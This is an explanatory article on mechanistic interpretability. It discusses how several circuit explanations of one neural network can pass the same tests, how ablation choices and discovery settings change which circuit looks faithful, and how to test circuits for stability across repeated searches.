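# How to choose between mechanistic explanations of a neural network that pass the same tests

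## What it means for several explanations to fit one network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. The work is similar to recovering the source code of a compiled program. A mechanistic explanation is an account of which algorithm a network runs for some behaviour and which parts of the network run it. Researchers test an explanation by interfering with the network and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

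Much of this work rests on the mostly unstated assumption that each behaviour has one mechanism. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that this assumption is false for language models, and others had already shown that it fails in networks of about a dozen neurons. Many explanations pass the usual tests, and some of them contradict one another. This is called non-identifiability, a term from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions leave only one possible value for it. A candidate set is all the explanations of one behaviour in one network that pass an agreed list of tests. A constraint is any further requirement that a researcher uses to choose within that set.

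### The parts of a network

A neural network computes its output through many simple arithmetic steps. Its weights are numbers set during training, and its activations are numbers it computes for each input. A neuron is one of these activations, calculated by taking a weighted sum of earlier activations and applying a simple nonlinear function. In a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the simplest design, neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before.

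Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude use a more elaborate design, the transformer. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which its components update step by step. Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head has one part that sets which earlier tokens matter for the current one and another part that determines what to copy from them, a division that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) sets out in detail. MLP layers then transform each token's numbers separately. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, one block of a transformer does this:

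$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_h \Delta_h(x_i) + \Delta_{\text{mlp}}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x_i$ is the residual stream as it enters the block, $\Delta_h$ is what attention head $h$ adds, and $\Delta_{\text{mlp}}$ is what the MLP layer adds after the heads have added theirs. The formula leaves out some rescaling. Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, a researcher can write the network's final state as the starting values plus one contribution from each component. The researcher can also draw the network as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output enters another's input.

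A circuit is a subgraph of that graph (a selection of its components and connections) that someone claims produces a given behaviour. Its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces what the full network does when the rest of the network is removed by a stated method.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes components, which are places where computation happens, from features, which are hypotheses about variables that the network uses. More concretely, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations, and a single neuron can help represent several features. Researchers train a separate model, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A penalty during training keeps nearly all dictionary entries at zero on any one input, which researchers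 hope will make each entry match one recognisable feature.

### Interfering with a network

Ablation means removing a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average, or to the value it takes on another input. The choice of replacement value can reverse the conclusion about whether the component matters. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked twelve neurons in a small language model answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. By the usual standard, the twelve neurons matter to the answer. But giving them the values they take on other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations hardly vary between questions, so zeroing them had removed a near-constant signal that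 the answer depends on. Yavuz found no evidence that it had also removed information about a particular capital, such as Paris.

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs. The first runs the network on the original input and stores its activations, the second uses an altered input that lacks the relevant information, and the third repeats one of these with a single component's activation taken from the other. Putting an altered value into the original run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, while putting an original value into the altered run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore that behaviour.

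### Which algorithm, and where

An explanation states an algorithm and gives its location in the network. Researchers can start with either one.

Some researchers find the circuit first, by pruning the network down to a subgraph that still produces the behaviour, and then try to work out what each remaining part computes. Others propose an algorithm first and search the network's activations for places that could hold its intermediate values. Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the first approach takes a lot of manual effort to assign meanings to a circuit, and that the second has no systematic way to come up with candidate algorithms for a complicated task.

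Two algorithms can give the same output on every input but compute different intermediate values. For example, XOR takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 exactly when they differ. One algorithm computes "a or b" and "not both a and b", then returns 1 if both are true. Another computes "a but not b" and "b but not a", then returns 1 if either is true.

| Inputs (a, b) | a OR b | NOT both | a but not b | b but not a | XOR |
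|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher suspects that some group of neurons in a network holds the value of "a OR b". She runs the network on (0, 0), but overwrites that group's activations with the ones it has on (1, 1). In the algorithm, "a OR b" is now 1 and "NOT both" is still 1 from the original input, so the swap counts as a match if the network outputs 1. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied this measure to the language model Alpaca. An IIA of 100% means that the algorithm predicts the result of every swap tried. Each score applies to an algorithm together with a mapping, which specifies which neurons hold which intermediate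 value.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Nobody can list all the possible explanations of a large model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) therefore trained MLPs small enough for a complete list on XOR and similar logical functions, and used both routes to search for explanations.

To go from circuit to interpretation, Méloux and colleagues enumerated the candidate circuits and kept those that reproduce the network's behaviour without error. For each remaining circuit, they then enumerated the ways to read its neurons as logic gates. This requires choosing which of a neuron's activations count as 0 and which as 1, and sometimes more than one choice is possible. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It is an OR gate if any value above 0 counts as 1, and an AND gate if only 2 does. They accepted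 a reading only if the gates fitted together consistently from input to output.

One XOR network contained 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit. That makes about 45,500 pairs of circuit and interpretation for a function whose truth table has only four rows.

Going from algorithm to location, they enumerated the ways to map each candidate XOR algorithm's intermediate values to groups of neurons, and scored each mapping by IIA. They found 159 perfect minimal mappings (meaning they included no spare neurons), spread over two different algorithms, even though IIA tests the network's inner workings as well as its output.

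When Méloux and colleagues widened the layers from 2 neurons to 5, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on more tasks lowered the count, but neither this nor longer training nor added noise removed the ambiguity. To check beyond toy logic tasks, they also examined a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and found 3,209 valid circuits.

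These counts grow partly because a wider network has far more subgraphs to try, and they don't measure how much the circuits that pass differ from each other. Two of the 85 circuits might differ only by one connection that has very little effect. It is harder to dismiss the finding that two algorithms pass in this way, because they differ in the computation itself.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, from 2026, examines when equivalent circuits appear. The experiments again use small MLPs on logical tasks, this time with systematic changes to the architecture and training. Larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, in line with the earlier result. Training methods that encourage sparsity, such as a penalty on the size of the weights, correlated only weakly with uniqueness. The strongest reported pattern was that on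 simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway while the number of redundant circuits rose. This is a reason for caution about the counts above, since a network can apparently have many circuits but only one underlying pathway.

Chen and colleagues looked for the same ambiguity in GPT-2, a real but old language model. Their main task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model must finish a sentence like "When Anna and Tom went out, Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". They searched for subgraphs that perform the task when every other connection is set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty on reusing its edges. Two of the resulting subgraphs, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, get every IOI example right but share only 96 edges. Their Jaccard overlap (the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges in the two subgraphs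 combined) is 4.1%.

Chen and colleagues also caution that the circuits Méloux and colleagues studied differ in kind from circuits in a transformer's residual stream, so the two results support each other only loosely. The results still suggest similar conclusions.

Yavuz found a smaller-scale case in three recent model families. The company Goodfire had shown that removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz built similar two-step questions and, rather than testing those 18 neurons, selected twelve for each question and patched in their activations from the question's first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could try them all. Among the questions where patching all twelve flipped the answer, Yavuz found two non-overlapping subsets that could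 each flip it alone in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident in its answer. They appeared in 13 of 15 low-margin cases and 4 of 13 high-margin cases. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so this pattern is tentative. The separate subsets also flip the answer only in that they make the model score the other name higher, and Yavuz did not check them by having the model write out its answer.

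### When two explanations conflict

Having many candidate explanations is a problem only if they disagree. Two explanations are incompatible when they cannot both be true of the same network at the same level of detail. The clearest sign is that they predict different results for some intervention. In the XOR network, for example, one researcher might claim that a group of neurons holds "a OR b" while another claims that it holds "a but not b". If we copy the group's activations from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0), the first explanation predicts an output of 1. The second predicts 0, because "a but not b" is 0 on both inputs and the swap should change nothing.

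Many apparent disagreements are milder than this. Sometimes one account is just coarser than the other, as "it sorts the list" is coarser than a step-by-step description of the sorting. Sun and Toneva note that at the finest level every network is an explanation of itself, and at the coarsest a single box labelled with the whole function is an explanation too. Both extremes are faithful but useless, so we can't say whether two explanations agree until we choose a level of detail.

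Sun and Toneva propose a criterion for accounts at comparable levels, under which two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To try it out, they wrote six algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers and inspect the result, and two use counting to detect duplicates. For each algorithm, they produced 100 networks that implement it, then tested whether similarity between internal representations could distinguish one algorithm's networks from another's. They scored the results on a scale from 0 (always distinguishable) to 1 (indistinguishable). The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms. All 600 networks solve the task with at least 96% accuracy, so output alone would not have separated them. The scores also suggest that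 interpretations can disagree to different degrees, since two ways of sorting have more in common with each other than with counting.

Differences in wiring are weaker evidence that two explanations conflict than they seem. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a single task, copying a token from earlier in a sequence, and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but further tests suggested that the models do not handle rare tokens by a special mechanism. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency range also helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections that most ranges shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between frequency ranges confirmed that the activations were interchangeable.

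The method could detect real differences. Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt under one cue and answer from memory under another, and the same procedure found circuits that differed in function as well as structure. So a difference between two circuits might reflect two mechanisms or only arbitrary choices in the search for a small subgraph.

Several circuits can each be enough to produce a behaviour, but only one can be how the network produces it, at least if that means nothing else contributes. Published work often moves from the weaker claim to the stronger one. *Position* (2026) lists the assumptions that activation patching needs for causal claims, including that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways and that patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. It notes that the original study of IOI in GPT-2 did not state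 that its circuit accounts for all the pathways.

The two GPT-2 subgraphs of Chen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the stronger claim, because they did not behave like parallel mechanisms that could each do the job alone. When the researchers removed the smaller subgraph and ran everything else, accuracy on IOI fell to 46.2%, about what guessing between the two names would give, even though 1,193 of the other subgraph's 1,289 edges remained. The 96 shared edges may matter a great deal, or the second subgraph may work only when the rest of the network is inactive. In either case, perfect performance in isolation does not establish that the intact network uses that subgraph in the same way.

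### Whether anyone needs a single answer

There are practical reasons to want a single explanation. An explanation that fits the tested inputs by luck may fail on others, and nobody can tell in advance which candidate will. If the search procedure could as easily have returned a rival, the published mechanism depends partly on the researcher's settings. And someone who wants to certify that a model does not rely on a forbidden piece of information can take little reassurance from an explanation that leaves it out if an equally well-supported one includes it.

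The pragmatic reply is that explanations are tools and only have to work. Méloux and colleagues note that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the aim is to predict or control a network's behaviour, and that some sciences accept several valid theories of the same thing. An engineer who wants the model to answer "Simba" does not care which of two sets of neurons she patches. On this view, it was a mistake to expect a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues add, however, that this reply does not work for anyone who wants interpretability to provide understanding.

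The reply works for prediction and control only while the rival explanations agree about the case at hand. They may disagree about a new input or an untried intervention. Removing a behaviour is also harder than producing one, because an engineer has to deal with every route by which the network could still produce it. Chen and colleagues found a three-edge subgraph for IOI, and when they ruled out any one of those edges, the search still found other subgraphs that did the task well. Someone who deleted one of the edges because of the three-edge explanation could have left the behaviour in place, despite acting on good evidence.

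## Setting the rules before comparing candidates

Whether two explanations are tied depends on the tests. Two researchers who use different ablation methods may get different sets of candidates for the same behaviour, even if neither has made a mistake. So before applying any constraint, a researcher should write down the behaviour to explain, the inputs on which the network shows it, the level of detail, the ablation method and the score.

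Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a faithfulness score as an average over two distributions, one of inputs and one of interventions. In symbols:

$$F(E) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; i \sim I}\,[\,s_E(x, i)\,]$$

Here $s_E(x,i)$ is how well explanation $E$ matches the network on input $x$ under intervention $i$, $D$ is the distribution of inputs and $I$ the distribution of interventions. A researcher who changes $D$ or $I$ measures a different quantity. The score also comes from a finite sample, so it needs a confidence interval, and candidates are still tied if the difference between their scores has no statistical support. Asiaee computed such intervals for digit-reading networks and for IOI circuits in GPT-2, and found that some apparent differences between methods had no such support.

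The level of detail at which circuits are compared can matter just as much. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs, then tested whether an ordinary model and one with 75% of its weights held at zero use the same circuit. They found little overlap when they compared groups of connections, sometimes close to what random selection would give, but far more when they compared the ten top-scoring attention heads. However, many heads had equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when they broke those ties at random instead of by a fixed rule.

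### How the ablation changes which circuit looks faithful

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices behind any ablation experiment:

- the size of the parts (whole heads, single neurons or learned features)
- whether to replace a part's output everywhere or only along particular connections
- the replacement value
- the token positions affected
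- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in an altered one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They reviewed seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices. (These choices concern scoring a finished circuit; a study of seven choices in the search itself comes up in the next section.)

Miller and colleagues then rescored the best-known circuit, which Wang and colleagues had found by hand for IOI in GPT-2. The score is the share of the model's margin between the right and wrong names that remains when only the circuit is left intact. Wang and colleagues got 87% by replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages, but they had described their circuit as a set of connections. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of heads, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured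 the right name more strongly than the full model does. Using activations from single prompts instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position.

Even the order of the arithmetic can change the result. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's margin is 2 on both. Averaging the margins first gives 2 divided by 2.5, or 80%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Miller and colleagues found that computing percentages first also gave a higher average on the real circuit. The percentages varied very widely between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands. A circuit can therefore average near 100% while matching the model on few individual prompts.

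The choice of method matters because different methods can rank the same candidates in different orders. Miller and colleagues show this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so that the algorithm is known exactly. One Tracr model reports, at each position in a string, what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. If a researcher replaces that signal with its value from another input, nothing changes, so circuits with and without the connection score the same. If she sets the signal to zero instead, the position information is lost and the circuit without the connection fails.

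An earlier evaluation defined the correct circuit for this model using zero ablation, but searched for it by replacing activations with those from other inputs. None of the three search methods it tested seemed to recover the circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for both steps, and had all three methods ablate connections, each method recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

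They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Someone who wants to know how GPT-2 works out that a name should come next should use zero ablation. Someone who takes that step for granted and asks only how the model picks the right name should use averages over similar prompts, because these preserve what the prompts have in common. For other choices, such as whether to use averages or single prompts, they think there is often no clearly correct answer.

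Fixing an ablation in advance also does not make it a good one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped some components of known circuits for others to make rivals of equal size. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on one set of prompts and tested its answers on another. In the Greater-Than task, a model must complete a range of years with a later year. When they ablated with activations from other prompts, the circuit with the worse answers got the higher faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs of rivals. Under zero ablation this happened in 53.4% of pairs, so choosing the circuit with the higher score was about as useful as choosing at random.

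Zero ablation is not always the worst choice. When Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with altered versions, replacing activations with averages produced such reversals in 33.9% of pairs, while replacing them with zeros did so in 3.9%. They attribute the reversals to the unusual inputs a circuit receives once the researcher has replaced everything around it. Restoring some of the original signals undid 96 of the 100 reversals they selected, which supports this explanation. However, their check on answers itself uses activations from other prompts, so the comparison probably favors ablation that uses them too.

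### Stating what the evidence leaves open

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) propose that with every claim about a network's internals, a researcher should state exactly what quantity she is estimating (the estimand), which interventions she allows, and which explanations those interventions cannot tell apart (the equivalence class). They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. A researcher cannot tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but she can with a magnet. Similarly, a tie between explanations may be due to the tools a researcher has used so far.

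The number of candidate explanations that can remain depends on what the explanation is for. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model towards a concept may require knowing only the group of directions that carries it, while editing a piece of knowledge requires knowing the individual elements. An engineer who only wants to steer the model could stop while several candidates remain.

The position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) similarly argues that authors should list their assumptions, stress-test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. The previous section's list of patching assumptions comes from this paper. Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found no section devoted to such disclosure.

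Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, are more concerned with how a researcher gets from an observation to a mechanism. They begin from the premise that every inference depends on how the researcher made the measurement, and add five principles, most of them with a precedent in neuroscience:

1. Treat the unit of explanation (neuron, feature, circuit) as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read task information from the whole population after excluding the neurons that individually responded to it.
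2. Separate information that is present from information that the system uses. Language models can encode grammatical properties that their task does not require.
3. Separate the fact that a part matters from what it does. Suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, but birds recover from permanent damage to the same region. The sudden effect came partly from disturbing other circuits.
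4. Work out how the parts depend on one another. When researchers silenced a motor-planning area on one side of a mouse's brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover in the time available, which suggests that each side can restore the other.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, then reconsider the unit of explanation.

Hu and colleagues intend their list of principles as a cycle, with the last leading back to the first. This is hard to reconcile with fixing the level of detail in advance. A reasonable compromise is to let researchers change the level, but require them to start again with a new set of candidates and rerun all the tests. Otherwise a researcher whose favourite explanation fails at the level of attention heads could keep changing levels until it passes.

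### Three questions to put to every constraint

Once the rules have produced a set of candidates, analysts can judge any further constraint by asking how many candidates it removes, whether it favours the right one in networks where researchers have planted the mechanism, and whether a second competent analyst, applying it independently, would keep the same candidate.

All three questions are necessary. The rule "keep whichever circuit comes first in alphabetical order" would remove 84 of the 85 perfect circuits in the XOR network of Méloux and colleagues, and any two analysts would agree on which one to keep. But the rule has nothing to do with how the network works, and only the second question tests for that.

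In a large model, a researcher can count only how many of the candidates she has found are removed by a constraint. If it removes all of them, either the constraint is too strict or the true explanation was not among the candidates.

A constraint should be specific enough that two people can apply it without consulting each other and reach the same answer. Some indirect evidence on how well analysts agree comes from studies that classified papers, which is a different job from choosing between circuits. Lin and Liu had two people code 30 papers for how they support causal claims. The general pattern matched their own audit, but some exact counts depended on the coding rules. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Their annotators' confidence ratings agreed barely more than chance (0.11, where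 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Analysts told to "prefer the more natural account" would probably agree no better.

### Networks with a planted mechanism

Answering the second question requires networks whose mechanism we already know. Tracr models are the clearest example, but they are very unlike trained networks. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two features share directions in activation space.

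Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to close this gap with *InterpBench*, a set of 86 small transformers trained to contain chosen circuits. Eighty-five implement Tracr programs, and one implements a simplified IOI circuit. During training, the researchers made the same activation swap in the chosen algorithm and in the transformer, and penalised the transformer whenever the two outputs differed. They also swapped transformer activations outside the chosen circuit and penalised any change in the output. The resulting weights are distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks.

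Networks with known, planted circuits can settle comparisons that hand-found circuits cannot. Earlier evaluations had found little difference between ACDC, a search method that ablates connections one at a time, and subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can switch off. ACDC was clearly better on 16 of the networks with planted circuits.

But the planted circuit is the right answer only for certain interventions. The penalty stops outside components from *varying* in ways that affect the output, but they can still contribute a constant signal, which zero ablation removes. Gupta and colleagues found that components outside the circuit do matter under zero ablation, and concede that their circuits may not be "entirely true". This probably explains part of a result from Geng and colleagues, who compared the planted circuit in one of these networks with altered versions of it. Under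 zero ablation, the circuit with the worse answers got the higher faithfulness score in 71.7% of pairs. When they used activations from other inputs instead of zeros, this happened in 1.1% of pairs.

These networks are also tiny, and each runs a single algorithm. A trained language model may spread a behaviour over several overlapping routes, or have no tidy mechanism for it, so we can't infer from success on a planted circuit how a constraint would behave in such a model. Failure is more informative, though it can also be an artefact. The planted networks had very small gradients, which may have handicapped the search methods that rely on them.

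The planted algorithms also bias this comparison because they are short programs, written to be intelligible. A constraint that favours short or intelligible explanations will therefore tend to pick the right answer on these networks, whether or not ordinary training produces mechanisms of that kind.

### Which virtues are evidence of truth

Philosophers of science have long asked how to choose between theories that fit the same data. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) combines four of their answers in an Explanatory Virtues Framework for mechanistic interpretability.

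| Source | Virtues |
|---|---|
| Bayesian (what should raise confidence in a theory) | Accuracy on the data, taken one observation at a time (descriptiveness) or jointly (co-explanation); precision of the predictions, divided in the same way into power and unification; prior probability |
| Thomas Kuhn | Accuracy, consistency, scope (the same as unification), simplicity, fruitfulness (success on new data) |
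| David Deutsch, building on Karl Popper | Falsifiability; being hard to vary |
| Nomological (explanation by laws) | Appeal to general principles |

They give most of these a formula. For example, an explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ measures its complexity. An edit that improves the fit must therefore cost at least as much in added complexity.

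Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a virtue as a property that reliably indicates truth, so they treat everything in the table as evidence. This is convincing for accuracy and fruitfulness, because a false explanation can fail on the data, and for consistency, because a contradiction cannot be true. Prior probability is only as reliable as the background knowledge behind it. Precision and falsifiability are different because a precise claim is less likely to be true before testing than a vague one that it implies, but passing the test supports it more.

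Simplicity is evidence for an explanation only if training tends to produce simple mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not count a full record of the network's arithmetic as a good explanation, mainly because it compresses nothing. That is a sensible reason to want a shorter explanation, but it doesn't show that the record is false. Similarly, unification and general laws are evidence only if networks reuse parts or obey those laws. Being hard to vary combines fit with simplicity, so it also depends on whether training favors simple mechanisms.

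Some kinds of simplicity depend only on how an explanation is presented. For example, a researcher can lower the number of entities in an explanation by grouping six heads under one name, without changing what she claims about the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that researchers with different goals will weigh the virtues differently, so two careful analysts could use the framework and keep different candidates. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think well of compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guarantee about the network's performance. These proofs belong in the later discussion of simplicity.

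### The order of the steps

Reproducibility comes first. If a circuit disappears when a researcher repeats the search with another seed or sample of prompts, she has little reason to test it further. Repeating the search shows which candidates depend on a particular seed or sample, but it can't show that a circuit is right, because a search can make the same mistake every time.

The next constraints use further evidence from new interventions, other prompts and tasks, the weights, the training history and independently trained networks. Any of these can contradict a candidate that passed the original tests.

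Preferences for simple or readable explanations come last because they can nearly always be used to choose one candidate over the others. A researcher who applied them first might discard the true explanation before any evidence could support it, and she would no longer see that the candidates had been tied.

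## Repeating circuit discovery to see which circuits return

A researcher searching for a circuit makes arbitrary choices of a few prompts from the many that would show the behaviour, a seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run) and several settings. If other prompts would have led her to a different circuit, the circuit she found depends on her prompts as well as on the network.

She can find out by repeating the search:

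1. Resample the prompts, ideally 100 times or more, and rerun the whole search each time. The usual method is the bootstrap. From a set of $n$ prompts, she draws $n$ at random with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and about 37% drop out.
2. Rerun the search with other seeds, and with other settings that a competent analyst could defend. She should keep these runs separate from the resampled ones, so that she can tell which kind of change alters the circuit.
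3. Compute the Jaccard overlap between every pair of circuits and compare it with the overlap between random circuits of the same size.
4. Count how often each edge appears, build a circuit from the edges found in most runs, and test its faithfulness. This last test is necessary because the combined circuit may differ from every circuit that the search returned.

Suppose two circuits in GPT-2 small have 200 edges each and an overlap of 0.04. If they share $s$ edges, they have $400 - s$ distinct edges between them, so

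$$\frac{s}{400 - s} = 0.04$$

and $s$ is about 15. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in total. Two random sets of 200 would share about 1.2 of them, which is an overlap of about 0.003. The two circuits therefore share far more than chance would give them, but each still has about 185 edges that the other lacks. Beating chance is a low bar.

The comparison has to use circuits of the same size because chance overlap grows with size. Two random circuits of 10,000 edges would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.18. Jaccard overlap is also misleading when two circuits differ greatly in size. If a 1,000-edge circuit contains all of a 10-edge circuit, their overlap is only 0.01. The share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger one is a better measure in such cases.

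### Where the variation enters

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, much like a survey result. (All three also worked on the XOR counts described earlier.) Their starting point is the effect of a single edge on a single prompt:

$$S(e, x, x') = Y\big(x, M_e(x')\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big)$$

Here $M_e(x)$ is what edge $e$ carries on the original prompt $x$, $M_e(x')$ is what it carries on an altered prompt $x'$, and $Y$ is a score for the output, such as the margin between two names. A search averages these effects over many prompts and keeps the edges with the largest averages.

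An edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt even before any search method is applied. Méloux and colleagues computed these effects exactly in GPT-2 small for IOI and Greater-Than, and the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean.

Measuring exact effects takes a lot of compute, because every edge requires separate runs of the network on every prompt. Many searches therefore approximate them with edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output score responds to small changes in that activation. The approximation adds its own noise. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

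Averaging over prompts reduces the noise in edge scores, but the final selection amplifies the noise that remains. If the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts equals its mean, an average over 100 prompts is still uncertain by about 10%. Two edges whose averages differ by less than that can easily swap ranks between samples. If the cut-off falls between them, one replaces the other in the circuit.

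Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, in which the model must choose the verb form that fits a singular or plural noun. Mean overlap between the circuits was 0.56 across bootstrap samples, 0.79 across newly generated datasets and 0.80 across paraphrased prompts.

Resampling the same prompts changed the circuit more than using new ones did, which is odd. One reason may be that a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original prompts. The bootstrap circuits were also less faithful. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, they disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. Circuits that poor would fail a faithfulness test whether or not they were stable, so the bootstrap average partly reflects failed searches.

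Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They list bootstrap results for eight combinations of model and task, and only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small passes, with an overlap of 1.00.

They also warn that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it. Noise from a small sample shrinks as the sample grows, while non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data. Adding prompts can give a researcher some idea of which one she faces. If the overlap rises towards 1, she needed more data. If it levels off well below 1, more prompts of the same kind probably won't help her choose between the circuits.

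### How much the analyst's settings matter

Changing the discovery method's settings can alter a circuit more than changing the prompts does. Méloux and colleagues ran seven variants of EAP on the same data in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and compared each resulting circuit with the median of the seven. For Greater-Than, one 10-edge circuit overlapped with the 28-edge median circuit by only 0.086, which works out to three shared edges. For IOI, the lowest overlap was 0.071, or one shared edge. However, all seven IOI circuits gave different outputs from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so the low IOI overlap mostly reflects differences among circuits that don't work.

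Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the settings much more systematically, though only for IOI in GPT-2 small. Mahale preregistered the study, fixing the analysis plan before the main run, and took every option from a published implementation. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. A circuit would be poor documentation if a second analyst, using the same tool on the same model, could file a contradictory one.

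The grid had seven choices and 18,480 combinations. One of the seven search objectives crashed in the software library, which left 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of these produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and how many components take part. Two circuits picked at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41%) described a widely distributed circuit in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) described a sparse circuit in the late layers.

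The table gives the disagreement that remains if all analysts agree on one of the seven choices and vary the rest.

| Choice that all analysts share | Options | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 73.2% |
| Score used to judge the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Method of ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective of the search | 7 (6 ran) | 70.2% |
| Score threshold a circuit must meet | 3 | 70.7% |
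| Type of altered prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Seed | 5 | 73.1% |

The seed accounts for almost none of the disagreement between circuits. In this study, the seed only selects which prompts the search uses, so the result does not cover other kinds of randomness. No single choice accounts for most of the disagreement, so standardizing one setting would not solve the problem.

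The headline figure still needs some care because more than half of the combinations (52.3%) produced no circuit that met the required score, and the losses were uneven across the four scores. Combinations that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model loses without the circuit, produced a circuit 99.7% of the time, compared with only 22% for sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit does alone. As a result, about half of the surviving circuits come from comprehensiveness, although it was meant to account for a quarter.

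Circuit size distorts the results even more. The surviving circuits range from 10 to 10,000 edges, and Mahale's figures on size imply that in 47% of pairs, one circuit has at least 25 times as many edges as the other. Such a pair could not overlap by more than 4% even if the larger circuit contained the smaller one. The median overlap of 4% is therefore weak evidence that the searches found different mechanisms.

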